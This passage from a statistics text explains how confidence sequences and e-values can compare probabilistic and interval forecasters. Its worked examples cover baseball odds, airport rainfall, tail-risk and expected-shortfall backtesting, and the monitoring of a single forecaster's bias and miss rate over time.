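- a fixed-time interval based on a normal approximation, which Lai, Gross and Shen published in 2011.

The fixed-time interval was the narrowest, followed by the asymptotic sequence, the slightly wider empirical Bernstein sequence, and the range-based sequence. With a normal mixture, the range-based half-width at t = 10,000 is at least about 0.030, even if the analyst tunes the mixture to that sample size.

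They then redrew the outcomes many times to estimate the cumulative miscoverage, the chance that an interval has missed Δ_t at least once by round t. For the fixed-time interval, this chance rose well above 5% and was still rising at the end. The range-based and empirical Bernstein sequences never missed. The guarantee allows a 5% chance of missing, so these sequences were wider than they needed to be on this data. They used the wider stitched boundary for the empirical Bernstein sequence because it is faster to compute.

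In further comparisons with other scores, the confidence sequences again covered Δ_t throughout, but the empirical Bernstein interval narrowed more slowly around the sudden changes, where its guess lagged.

### Ten years of baseball

The baseball data cover all 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019. Betting odds have to be converted to probabilities. For example, odds of −140 for one team and +120 for the other imply probabilities of 0.58 and 0.45, which add up to more than 1 because of the bookmaker's margin. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.56 and 0.44.

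The table compares four forecasters with the odds. Negative values mean that the odds had the better Brier score.

| Forecaster | 95% interval for Δ_t after the last game |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | −0.00265 to −0.00061 |
| Each team's win percentage, adjusted for the previous season | −0.00980 to −0.00596 |
| Always 0.5 | −0.01115 to −0.00713 |
| K29, an algorithm designed to give calibrated forecasts | −0.01392 to −0.00905 |

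All four did worse than the odds. FiveThirtyEight's average shortfall was small, about 0.0016, compared with 0.0091 for a forecaster who always says 0.5. FiveThirtyEight therefore achieved about four fifths of the odds' advantage over that forecaster. FiveThirtyEight's interval was below zero from roughly the 10,000th game. The interval excludes zero when the e-value against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight had always been at least as good as the odds on average reaches 40. At the end, this e-value was 2,979.

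A range-based confidence sequence would not have excluded zero. For differences between −1 and 1, a normal mixture tuned to 25,165 games has a half-width of 3.04/√25,165, or 0.019, compared with 0.001 for the empirical Bernstein interval. It would run from about −0.021 to 0.018. With the same average difference, the mixture would need about 3.5 million games, or nearly 1,400 years of baseball, to exclude zero, even if it were tuned to that sample size.

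The gap arises because the two forecasters usually agreed. The surprise in a score difference is

d_i − δ_i = 2(p_i − q_i)(y_i − r_i)

and its standard deviation is 2|p_i − q_i| · √(r_i(1 − r_i)). For an even match, this is simply the distance between the two forecasts. Working backwards from the published interval and e-value gives V̂_t ≈ 40 for the whole decade, or a typical deviation of 0.04 per game. That corresponds to a disagreement of about four percentage points, whereas the range-based method allows for a standard deviation of 1. The outcome of a baseball game is very uncertain, but most of that uncertainty affects both forecasters' scores equally and drops out of the difference.

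For the Brier score, a range-based method can also exploit this agreement. Once both forecasts are known, d_i can take only two values, which are 2|p_i − q_i| apart. Applying Hoeffding's lemma with that range for each game gives the normal mixture with V_t = Σ(p_i − q_i)². In the baseball data, V_t would be about 41, and a mixture tuned to that value would have a half-width of about 0.0008, slightly narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval. The empirical Bernstein interval would be narrower for events with probabilities near 0 or 1, because their variance is much smaller than the range-based bound.

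These intervals describe only the games already played. Either forecaster could improve or get worse next season, and no method can rule that out without assuming that the future resembles the past. The guarantee applies to each pair of forecasters separately. An analyst who wants all ten comparisons among the five forecasters to hold together at the 95% level could give each an error probability of 0.005. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) handles several forecasters at once by keeping a set of those that may still be the best. *e-Values for Real-Time Residential Electricity Demand Forecast Model Selection* (2024) applies the two-forecaster method to household electricity use and converts the limits back to watts, which are easier to interpret than score differences.

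### Better on average or better at least once

The e-value of 2,979 is evidence against a weak hypothesis. In general, the weak hypothesis for A and B is that A has never been ahead on average:

Δ_t ≤ 0 for every t

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, had earlier tested a strong hypothesis, that A is not better on any single occasion:

δ_t ≤ 0 for every t

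The strong hypothesis implies the weak one, so it is easier to reject, but we learn less from rejecting it. Suppose A's expected score is 0.1 higher than B's every Sunday and 1 lower on the other six days. If the record starts on a Monday, A is never ahead on average, and after each full week Δ_t is −0.84. The weak hypothesis is therefore true, but the Sundays make the strong one false, and a powerful test will eventually reject it, even though almost anyone would prefer B's forecasts. Choe and Ramdas consider the strong hypothesis reasonable when, for example, one data scientist compares a model with a more sophisticated version of it. We rarely expect one of two unrelated forecasters to be at least as good as the other every time.

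The two hypotheses need different processes. Henzi and Ziegel multiply bets. Suppose A forecasts rain with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. If a gambler stakes a share λ of the capital on A, the capital is multiplied by 1 + 1.5λ if it rains and by 1 − λ if it doesn't. The expected factor is at most 1 when the true probability is at most 0.4, halfway between the forecasts, which is exactly when A's expected Brier score is no higher than B's. Under the strong hypothesis this holds every day, so the capital is a supermartingale. Under the weak hypothesis, A could still be the better forecaster on Sundays, and a gambler who bet only on those days could get rich. The same problem prevents betting intervals from following a drifting mean.

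The e-process for the weak hypothesis uses the same λ every day:

exp{λΣd_i − ψ(λ)V̂_t}

Here ψ is the empirical Bernstein penalty, rescaled for differences between −1 and 1. If Δ_t ≤ 0, then Σδ_i ≤ 0, so replacing Σd_i with Σ(d_i − δ_i) cannot decrease this expression. This replacement gives the supermartingale used to build the confidence sequence. The e-process therefore never exceeds a supermartingale when the weak hypothesis is true, and this still holds after averaging over λ.

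Someone interested in Sundays can also compare the forecasters on Sundays alone. The confidence sequence remains valid on any subset of days if the rule for including a day uses only what is known before that day's outcome.

### Rain at four airports

Choe and Ramdas applied both hypotheses to forecasts that Henzi and Ziegel had studied. The data run from 2007 to the start of 2017 and cover Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich. Weather centres run a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and statistical methods then convert the results into a probability of rain. The study compared three such methods:

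- isotonic regression, which assumes little more than that higher model forecasts go with more rain;
- a logistic regression that also models how the uncertainty varies from day to day;
- a simpler logistic regression without that last feature.

Each method learned from the first half of the data, and the comparison used the second half. The next table gives e-values at the end of the record for forecasts one day ahead. "Average" refers to the weak hypothesis and "ever" to the strong one. An e-value of 20 corresponds to a 90% interval that excludes zero.

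| Airport | Days compared | Isotonic better than simpler logistic: average | Ever | Full logistic better than simpler logistic: average | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 1,703 | over 100 | over 100 | 1.1 | over 100 |
| Frankfurt | 1,809 | 1.3 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |
| London | 1,128 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Zurich | 1,621 | 6.7 | 26 | over 100 | 62 |

In Frankfurt, there is strong evidence that isotonic regression was better than the simpler logistic method on some days, but almost none that it was better on average. The 90% confidence sequences showed that isotonic regression was better than both logistic methods in Brussels, and that the full logistic method was better than the simpler one in Frankfurt and Zurich. They showed no other differences, and none in London, which had the fewest days.

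In the Brussels comparison, the interval first showed isotonic regression ahead of the simpler logistic method in 2012. It included zero again from late 2012 to late 2015, then again showed isotonic regression ahead in 2016.

### What the older tests assume

Economists usually compare forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It assumes that the score differences are stationary, meaning that their mean is constant and the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart they are in time. Sudden changes like those in the simulation violate this assumption. The method uses a normal approximation for the average difference to test whether the mean is zero. That approximation can fail when the forecasts concern rare events and few have occurred, a problem that *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) examines.

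Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White relaxed the stationarity assumption in 2006. Their test checks whether the expected difference is zero at every time, given the information available then. But it requires each forecaster to use only a fixed number of past observations, and it requires mixing, which means that the dependence between distant observations fades quickly enough.

| Method | Hypothesis tested | Main assumptions | Valid at every look? |
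|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Mariano | The mean score difference is zero | Stationary differences, large sample | No |
| Giacomini and White | The expected difference is zero at every time, given the past | Limited memory, fading dependence, large sample | No |
| Henzi and Ziegel | A is never better | Yes-or-no outcomes | Yes |
| Choe and Ramdas | A is never ahead on average | Bounded score differences | Yes |

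Checking the results repeatedly invalidates the older tests even when their other assumptions hold. Choe and Ramdas simulated an optimist and a pessimist whose forecasts were always equally far from the true probability, so neither was better. The chance of having wrongly declared a winner passed 5% after roughly 100 rounds for the Diebold-Mariano test and 1,000 rounds for the Giacomini-White test, and it kept rising.

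Protecting against repeated looks can add little delay in detecting a change. In another simulation, two forecasters were almost equal for 7,000 rounds, and then one moved ahead. All four methods detected the change near round 7,300. This was a single example with a large change, so it doesn't show that the delay is always small.

### Logarithmic scores

The logarithmic score is log p if the event occurs and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is proper but has no lower limit. One remedy is to replace probabilities below some small number, such as 0.01, with that number before taking the logarithm. The confidence sequence then works, but the truncated score is no longer proper.

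Choe and Ramdas instead use a normalisation that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. It divides the score difference by the value it would have if the outcome favoured A:

w = [S(p, y) − S(q, y)] / [S(p, z) − S(q, z)]

where z is 1 if p > q and 0 otherwise. If the outcome favours A, w is exactly 1. For any proper score, w is zero or negative if the outcome favours B. With the logarithmic score and q = 0.5, a forecast of p = 0.6 earns 1 if the event occurs and −1.22 if it doesn't. For p = 0.99 the penalty is −5.7.

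Since w never exceeds 1 but has no fixed lower limit, the data can give only an upper limit for its running mean, the reverse of the storm damage case. An upper limit below zero shows that A is worse. Against the betting odds, the 95% upper limit is −0.010 for FiveThirtyEight and −0.052 for the forecaster who always says 0.5, so the odds are better on this measure too. A two-sided interval is possible if B's forecasts stay away from 0 and 1 and the underlying score is bounded, like the Brier score.

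After normalisation, an outcome that favours A counts as 1 whether the forecasts differ by one percentage point or by fifty, so A can have a positive average w and still have a lower average logarithmic score than its rival. For unbounded scores in general, an asymptotic confidence sequence still targets the original score difference, but its coverage is not exact.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

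The martingale argument needs each outcome to arrive before the next forecasts. This fails when forecasters predict rain two days ahead. On Monday they forecast for Wednesday, and on Tuesday for Thursday. A fair comparison averages the expected score differences given what the forecasters knew when they made each forecast. The surprise is the actual score difference minus the expected one. Tuesday's weather gives information about the surprise in Monday's forecasts before Wednesday's outcome is known. Given that information, the surprise no longer has mean zero, so the sum of surprises is not a martingale from day to day.

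The standard solution is to split the forecasts into streams. With two-day forecasts, those made on odd days form one stream and those made on even days form another. Within a stream, each outcome is known by the time the next forecast is made, so the usual argument works. Forecasts h steps ahead require h streams, and the difficulty is combining them.

In their original paper, Choe and Ramdas combined the evidence from the streams but left open how to construct a tight confidence sequence. Their process for the weak hypothesis uses the stream with the least evidence, which makes it very cautious. In the rainfall data, its largest value for any forecast two to five days ahead was 2.2. They obtained much stronger evidence, with some values above 100, against the narrower hypothesis that A is not better on average in any stream. Rejecting that hypothesis may only mean that A was better on,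 say, odd-numbered days.

Later work improved how evidence is combined. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains why multiplying evidence fails for longer horizons and describes two ways to fix tests of calibration. One changes the stopping rule, and the other, which Henzi and Ziegel used, shrinks each factor to allow for the worst results of bets still to come. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, take the highest value each stream's e-process has reached, reduce it with a function called an adjuster, and average the results. With a common adjuster, (e − 1 − log e)/(log e)², a peak of 1,000 becomes about 21. The average is valid at any stopping time, but it measures evidence against the narrower hypothesis and gives no interval for the size of the difference.

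Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, construct an interval for forecasts several steps ahead. It estimates the average conditional probability that a prediction interval misses the outcome. They run an empirical Bernstein sequence on each stream with a share of the permitted error, add up the streams' sums and boundaries, and divide by the total number of forecasts. They compare losses between methods only for one-step-ahead forecasts, but their proof for misses requires only bounded observations and a predictable guess. The same steps therefore give a valid confidence sequence for Brier score differences at any horizon.

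The interval is wide, however. Each of h equal streams has a boundary about 1/√h times as high as the boundary for all the data, so adding the h boundaries multiplies the width by about √h. Splitting the error probability among the streams widens the interval further. For a normal mixture tuned to each stream, the combined interval is about 1.5 times as wide as a one-step interval for two-day forecasts and 2.6 times as wide for five-day forecasts. Some of this extra width is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a single piece of news can affect the outcomes of h forecasts already made, and those outcomes can all differ from their expected values in the same direction.

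## Comparing forecasts of rare extremes

An electricity company may want a range that contains tomorrow's demand 99 times out of 100, and a bank has to state how much it could lose on its worst days. Comparing two forecasters of such extremes takes much more data than comparing forecasts of rain, because most days provide no evidence about which one is better. *Comparing tail forecasts*, an October 2026 preprint by Raphael Coelho, calculates how much more. The work is very new and has only one author, but the proof that its intervals are valid takes only a few lines, and simulations by others support some of its findings.

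### Scores that move only on misses

An interval forecast has a lower end l and an upper end u. In this section, α is the miss rate that the interval aims at, so α = 0.01 for a 99% interval, and ε is the permitted error of the confidence sequence, set at 0.05. If the outcome is y, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval)

Lower scores are better. The distance between the outcome y and the interval is zero when y falls inside the interval. For a 99% interval, each unit of distance adds as much to the score as 200 units of width.

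Suppose A forecasts a temperature between 10 and 20 °C and B forecasts one between 9 and 22 °C, both at the 99% level.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| 21 °C | 210 | 13 | +197 |
| 22 °C | 410 | 13 | +397 |
| 30 °C | 2,010 | 1,613 | +397 |

Whenever the outcome falls inside both intervals, the difference is 10 − 13 = −3, which is the difference between their widths and can be computed the day before. A's small gains on ordinary days are therefore not evidence of skill. Only misses, rounds in which the outcome falls outside at least one of the intervals, provide such evidence. A single day at 22 °C cancels the gains of 132 ordinary days.

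The difference between the two scores is bounded, even though each score can grow without limit. Above 22 °C both penalties rise at the same rate, so the difference stays at 397. The two forecasts therefore determine the range of the difference before the outcome is known. *Sequential model confidence sets* had already used this type of bound for quantile forecasts, in case studies of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. Coelho adds that the difference departs from a known value only on misses.

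### A confidence sequence built on the misses

Let d_i be A's score minus B's in round i. The target is Δ_t, the running predictive mean of these differences. A positive value now means that B has been better. The empirical Bernstein proof works with any predictable guess for the next observation. We use the width difference c_i, which Coelho calls the predictable centre. The deviation D_i = d_i − c_i is zero in every round without a miss.

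Let R_i be the furthest that d_i could fall below c_i. For each λ > 0 and each candidate value m, the process is

exp{λ Σ(d_i − m) − Σ ψ_E(λR_i) · D_i²/R_i²}

Fan's inequality applies to D_i/R_i, which is never below −1, with λR_i in place of λ. The rest of the proof is the same as before. If A's interval lies inside B's, as in the temperature example, the difference cannot fall below the centre, so R_i = 0 and the penalty for that round is λ²D_i²/2. If λR_i reaches 1, the process for that λ drops to zero and stays there.

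The analyst chooses a grid of K values, λ₀, λ₀/2, λ₀/4 and so on, and averages the K processes. The lower limit for Δ_t is the m at which this average equals 2/ε. The average falls as m rises, so a one-dimensional root search can find that m. The same calculation with −d_i gives the upper limit.

The confidence sequence is valid if, before each outcome, the analyst knows a centre and a range that is certain to contain d_i. Any two finite intervals determine both. The sequence stays valid for any distribution and any dependence among the outcomes, even if the intervals miss far more often than their stated rate. It also stays valid if Δ_t drifts, because each process keeps the same λ throughout.

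An analyst who plans to stop after a known number of rounds can tune the grid. Coelho's tuned version uses the first 10% of rounds to compute v, an estimate of the average D_i². It then puts half the weight on λ = √(2 log(4/ε)/(nv)), where n is the number of rounds left. The resulting interval covers the average difference over those n rounds only.

For forecasts issued several days ahead, Coelho conditions on everything known just before the outcome, not on what the forecasters knew when they issued their intervals. This avoids splitting the forecasts into streams, but it changes the quantity being estimated, because the expected differences now reflect information that neither forecaster had.

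### 99% intervals over 10,000 rounds

Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. B issues the exact 99% interval, which extends 2.576 on either side of zero, and A issues one that extends 2.382 on either side. A's interval is 0.388 narrower overall, but it misses with probability 0.0172, and its expected score is 0.129 worse than B's.

Over 10,000 rounds we expect about 172 misses. In the other 9,828 rounds the difference is −0.388, in A's favour. On a miss it can be up to 38.8 higher. The squared deviations add up to about 183,000, all from the misses. If half the weight is on the best λ, the lower limit is about 0.127 below the observed average. With an observed average of 0.129, the limit is just above zero, so 10,000 rounds are barely enough to show that B is better.

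A range-based sequence has to allow for the full range of 38.8 in every round. Even with the best λ, its half-width after 10,000 rounds is 0.53, four times the difference we want to detect. It would need about 167,000 rounds to reduce the half-width to 0.129.

A range-based method that used both forecasts worked well for baseball, but here the difference is near one end of its range 98% of the time.

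### Rounds grow like 1/α, misses do not

Let H be the largest distance between corresponding endpoints of the two intervals. A miss can move the difference by up to 2H/α from its centre, and misses occur in a fraction of rounds proportional to α, so the average squared deviation is of order (H/α)² · α = H²/α. The number of rounds needed to detect an average difference Δ is proportional to this quantity divided by Δ², so it grows like 1/α. A range-based method uses the squared range, which is of order H²/α², so it needs more rounds by a further factor of order 1/α.

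Coelho proves a precise version. Suppose that each interval's conditional miss probability never exceeds Cα, that Δ_t is at least Δ > 0, and that the grid covers a wide enough span of λ. Then the lower limit is above zero with probability at least 1 − β once

t ≥ (ℓ/α) · (768 · C · H²/Δ² + 44 · H/Δ), where ℓ = log(2K/ε) + log(2/β)

The expected number of misses by then is at most 2Cαt, and α cancels out of this bound. The constants are very loose. With K = 20 and β = 1/2, the formula gives about 2.5 million rounds in the normal example, while the median in Coelho's simulations was between 11,000 and 14,000 rounds.

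No other method can improve the rate for every pair of forecasters. To prove this, Coelho gives A and B the same lower endpoint and sets B's upper endpoint H above A's. The outcome either falls inside both intervals or lands exactly on B's upper endpoint, which is a miss for A. If misses have probability α/2, the forecasters tie. If that probability is higher, B is better. Comparing the forecasters thus amounts to telling two rare-event probabilities apart, such as 0.5% and 0.75% for 99% intervals. Any test whose two error probabilities are both at most ε needs at least

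2(1 − α/2) · (H²/(αΔ²)) · log(1/(4ε)) rounds

For Δ = H/2, this is 58 rounds for 80% intervals and 1,281 rounds for 99% intervals. A's expected number of misses is about six in both cases.

The simulations compared the exact normal interval with one that was slightly too narrow or too wide, for α from 0.2 down to 0.005. The miss-based sequence detected the worse interval after a median of 191 to 237 misses when it was too narrow and 126 to 181 when it was too wide, and these counts did not grow as α fell. The range-based sequence needed 1.2 to 1.7 times as many rounds as the miss-based one at α = 0.2, and 50 to 73 times as many at α = 0.005.

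### How the Diebold-Mariano test goes wrong

The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. If every outcome in the sample falls inside both forecasters' intervals, the narrower interval always scores better, and the estimated standard error reflects only the day-to-day variation in the widths. If the widths are also constant, the estimated standard error is zero, and the forecaster with the narrower intervals appears certain to be better.

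With a miss probability of 1%, the chance of no misses in 250 rounds is 8%. The test should wrongly favour the narrower forecaster at most 2.5% of the time. Coelho also proves that when the expected number of misses is small, a test with valid error control almost never declares the narrower forecaster better. The Diebold-Mariano test's extra rejections in such samples therefore do not indicate greater power.

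The bias persists even when a sample contains a few misses. If it contains fewer than usual, its average is misleading and its standard error is too small, and these errors compound.

To measure the errors, Coelho simulated a narrow and a wide interval with equal expected scores, 1,000 times for each α. For the Diebold-Mariano test and its bootstrap version, the table shows how often the test favours the narrower interval, which should be 2.5% of the time. For the asymptotic confidence sequence, it shows how often the sequence has excluded zero at any look so far, which should be at most 5% of the time.

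| Outcomes | α | Rounds | Expected misses | Diebold-Mariano | Bootstrap-t | Asymptotic sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2 | 250 | 69 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 250 | 24 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| Normal | 0.01 | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 0.8% | 57.5% |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.01 | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 6.4% | 72.2% |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.01 | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 75.1% |

The miss-based sequence wrongly excluded zero in at most 0.1% of runs, and the range-based one never did. The Diebold-Mariano test's false rejection rate was more than twice the nominal rate in every case where the narrower interval was expected to miss fewer than 25 times, and in one heavy-tailed case with 63 expected misses. Two standard small-sample corrections hardly helped, because they adjust the standard error and the problem is skewness. Many small differences favour one forecaster, while a few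 large ones favour the other.

The bootstrap-t test redraws the rounds at random many times and recomputes the statistic each time. It then uses the resulting distribution instead of the normal one, which captures the skewness. The test's rate stayed at or below 3.6% except in the case with only four expected misses.

The asymptotic sequence failed mostly in the early rounds. Coelho began monitoring at round 31, when a normal series with α = 0.01 has had fewer than one miss on average, so the estimated variance is often far too small. When the skewness is milder, a short delay can be enough. In a simulation with exponential errors, *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reduced the error rate from 5.3% to 2.0% by starting after five observations. For rare events, monitoring has to wait until enough misses have occurred.

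When misses are plentiful, the Diebold-Mariano test is reliable and more powerful than the tuned miss-based sequence. The sequence took 1.9 to 3.3 times as many rounds to reach the same power, but its guarantee holds at every look.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, found the same bias by simulating stock returns. The true model had heavy tails, while the other model assumed normal tails and so underestimated the risk. Both forecast the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days. With 251 days of data, the test significantly favoured the wrong model in 10.1% of samples and the right one in only 0.5%. With 2,500 days, it favoured the wrong model in 0.8% of samples and the right one in 8.6%.

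Bauer is more sceptical about the bootstrap, since many short samples do not represent the process that generated them. The two findings are compatible because Bauer used the bootstrap in these comparisons to estimate the variance, whereas Coelho used it to estimate the whole distribution of the statistic. But resampling cannot produce misses that are not in the sample.

Heavy tails cause a separate problem. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that when score differences have infinite variance, a 5% Diebold-Mariano test can reject a true hypothesis of equal skill up to 70% of the time, whatever the sample size. They recommend critical values based on subsamples, which are valid in large samples but do not protect against repeated looks at the data.

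### Six conformal methods on seven data sets

Online conformal methods adjust their intervals after each outcome so that the long-run miss rate approaches a target. Methods with nearly the same miss rate can differ in how wide their intervals are and when they miss. Coelho compared six of them on seven data sets, including electricity prices, road traffic and an exchange rate. Pairing the methods within each data set gives 105 pairs at each target level. The evaluation periods ranged from about 5,500 to 66,000 rounds, with slightly fewer rounds for some series at the 99% level.

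| Target coverage | Median misses per pair | Diebold-Mariano separates | Miss-based sequence separates | Range-based sequence separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,905 | 82% | 70% | 44% |
| 90% | 1,982 | 67% | 48% | 27% |
| 95% | 978 | 65% | 39% | 17% |
| 99% | 179 | 54% | 18% | 0% |

At the 99% level, the median pair had 179 misses in more than 10,000 rounds. Coelho then applied each method to the first half of the data and checked whether its significant results had the same sign as the average difference in the second half. At the 99% level, the signs matched for 90% of the 49 significant Diebold-Mariano results and for all 15 from the miss-based sequence.

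One method may really have been better in the first half and worse in the second, so a change of sign is not necessarily an error. Coelho also chose each method's settings using the whole period, so the halves are not fully separate.

### Expected shortfall: proof in one direction only

Banks forecast two measures of extreme loss. Value-at-risk at the 97.5% level is the loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days. Expected shortfall, which capital rules now use, is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. No scoring function rewards honest forecasts of expected shortfall alone, but some reward honest forecasts of the two measures together. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, examined how regulators could use such scores to compare a bank's model with a benchmark.

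Coelho uses the following score for a loss L, where τ = 0.025 and lower is again better:

max(L − V, 0)/(τE) + V/E + log E − 1

Suppose A and B both forecast a value-at-risk of 2% of the portfolio, but A's expected shortfall is 2.5% and B's is 3%. A is less conservative and would hold less capital. On a day when the loss stays below 2%, the score difference is −0.049, slightly in A's favour. Each percentage point of loss beyond 2% adds 2.67 to the difference, so it reaches 7.95 for a loss of 5% and 47.95 for a loss of 20%.

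The difference between the scores of two value-at-risk forecasts, A and B, has no upper limit, unlike the difference between interval scores. A catastrophic loss that has not yet happened could make A's true average score worse than B's, just as the unseen flood raised the true average storm damage. Coelho proves that no test can show that A is better without an assumption about the largest losses. Without one, any test that wrongly declares A better with probability at most ε also has probability at most ε of declaring A better when it really is. This holds even if both forecasts are known to be nearly correct.

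The analyst can show that A is worse by treating any loss above a cap as equal to the cap, which Coelho sets at twice the more conservative expected shortfall, or 6% here. Capping can only lower the difference, so a lower limit computed from the capped values is also valid for the original ones. If the more conservative forecaster changes from day to day, the result covers only the days on which A was less conservative. Selecting those days is legitimate because the analyst can identify them in advance from the forecasts.

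A known maximum loss would allow conclusions in both directions. *Comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) develops sequential comparisons that include expected shortfall and, as Coelho notes, assumes such a bound. A test of a single bank's forecasts doesn't need a bound if it checks only for underestimated risk, as in *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022), because huge losses then count as evidence against the bank. That test also requires value-at-risk forecasts. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes that requirement but assumes either independent, identically distributed losses or a particular time-series model.

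### Seven stock indices

Coelho compared six standard risk models on seven stock indices, using prices from January 2000 to September 2026. Regulators usually judge models on 250 days of data, so he split the record into 250-day windows and ran the Diebold-Mariano test on every pair of models in each window. At the 97.5% level, the median window contained nine days on which the loss exceeded at least one of the two models' value-at-risk forecasts.

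Of the 2,130 tests, 18% were significant, and 73% of those favoured the less conservative model. Coelho then compared each significant result with the average score difference on all the remaining days. The average had the opposite sign for 18.4% of the results that favoured the less conservative model (roughly 51 of 277) and 6.9% of those that favoured the more conservative one (roughly 7 of 102).

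Some of these reversals may reflect real changes in which model was better. But there is no obvious reason why such changes would produce more reversals in one direction, as the test's bias would. The tests also share returns and calendar periods, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Allowing for this, Coelho estimates the gap between the two reversal rates at 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. With bootstrap-t critical values, only 51% of significant results favoured the less conservative model, and the reversal rates were 12.9% and 9.5%.

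The one-sided confidence sequence was never conclusive within a window. Over the full record, it showed for 48% of pairs that the less conservative model had been worse on the days when it was less conservative. The median number of such days per pair was 203.

Waiting decades for data is impractical for a regulator, so Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, pool data across assets. They tested 99% value-at-risk forecasts on 92 large American stocks over 502 days, with about 460 expected exceedances, compared with five for a single stock. This was enough to rank three forecasting methods, with every p-value below 0.001. The test allows only one planned look at the data, and it requires extreme losses to be only weakly related across most stocks, which is least likely to hold in a market crash.

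## Monitoring one forecaster: bias, miss rates and capped losses

We can check a single forecaster against the outcomes. The simplest check is whether the average forecast lies inside the confidence sequence for μ_t. Similar checks work for the miss rate of prediction sets and the errors of a deployed model, provided the monitored quantity has a known range.

### The average forecast

Suppose a forecaster has issued 1,000 rain probabilities that average 0.30, and it has rained on 36% of the days. The known-range mixture has a half-width of 0.048, so its interval for μ_t is 0.312 to 0.408. At the 95% level, the forecasts were therefore too low on average, by 0.012 to 0.108.

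We learn less when a forecaster passes the check, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the forecaster says 0.30 every day, while the true probability is 0.10 in the dry half of the year and 0.50 in the wet half. The forecasts are off by 0.20 every day, but the check finds nothing. As with the Sundays in the comparison of two forecasters, the analyst can run a separate check for each season, or for all days with a forecast above 0.5. Splitting the 1,000 days into two seasons and allowing each season's check half of the permitted error probability raises the half-width from 0.048 to 0.075, which is still small enough to reveal errors of 0.20.

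### How long a change takes to show

A long record also hides recent changes. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.30 for 5,000 rounds, as forecast, and then jumps to 0.40 while the forecaster goes on saying 0.30. After n more rounds, the outcomes exceed the forecasts by about 0.10 · n in total. The interval excludes the average forecast once this excess is larger than t times the half-width:

0.10 · n > √((V + ρ) · log((V + ρ)/(α²ρ))), with V = (5,000 + n)/4

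With α = 0.05 and ρ = 31.5, this takes about 1,260 rounds, or almost three and a half years of daily forecasts. By then μ_t has risen only to 0.320. Chance can easily make the delay 400 rounds shorter or longer. Better tuning hardly helps, since even the best ρ for that sample size gives a delay of about 1,200 rounds.

The same check would have taken about 264 rounds to detect the problem if the forecaster had been wrong from the start, and would take about 4,040 if the problem began after 50,000 good rounds. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the past record, because the boundary on the sum of surprises grows at about that rate.

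### Restarts and windows

An analyst can shorten the delay by starting a new confidence sequence every 1,000 rounds. Each sequence covers the average conditional mean since its own start, and each adds a chance of error. To keep the total error probability within α = 0.05, the analyst can give the k-th sequence an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), since these values add up to α. The sixth sequence, which starts after round 5,000, then has an error probability of about 0.0012.

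The table shows the delay for a change that coincides with a restart and for one that comes halfway between two restarts.

| Monitor | Permitted error | Delay, change after round 5,000 | Delay, change after round 5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restarted | 5% in total | 1,260 | 1,320 |
| Restarted, error shared out | 5% in total | 476 | 990 |
| Restarted, full error each time | 5% per restart | 264 | 474 |

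In the second row, the change after round 5,500 goes unnoticed until the next sequence starts, because the older one still averages in 500 good rounds. In the third row, the guarantee no longer covers the whole record. On average there is at most one false alarm per 20 restarts, or 20,000 rounds, but the chance of at least one in that time could reach 64% if the sequences were independent. This risk may be acceptable when a false alarm only leads someone to inspect the forecasts. The analyst can also run the long sequence beside the restarted ones, giving it part of the permitted error, to keep the precision of the full record.

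An analyst can also track the average over the latest 1,000 rounds. The total over this window is the total up to now minus the total up to 1,000 rounds ago. A single confidence sequence bounds both totals, but their margins add up. At t = 6,000 the margins are 123 and 111, so the half-width for the window is 234/1,000, or 0.234, almost five times that of a fresh sequence after 1,000 rounds. The window's half-width also keeps growing as the record gets longer. But the guarantee covers every window at once, including one the analyst picks in hindsight.

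We can more quickly test the stronger hypothesis that every forecast was right. Under that hypothesis we know each day's conditional mean, so a gambler can bet against the forecasts and change stakes freely. Suppose the gambler sets aside 1/42 of a dollar, the same share as above, for bets that start after round 5,000, and bets as if the probability were 0.40. The capital then reaches $20 after about 300 rounds. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that some forecasts were wrong, and their errors may cancel.

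### Miss rates of prediction sets

A prediction set, such as an interval forecast, gets a score of 1 if it misses the outcome and 0 if it contains it. The conditional mean of this score is the probability of a miss given everything known when the forecaster issued the set. The running average of these probabilities is the usual target μ_t.

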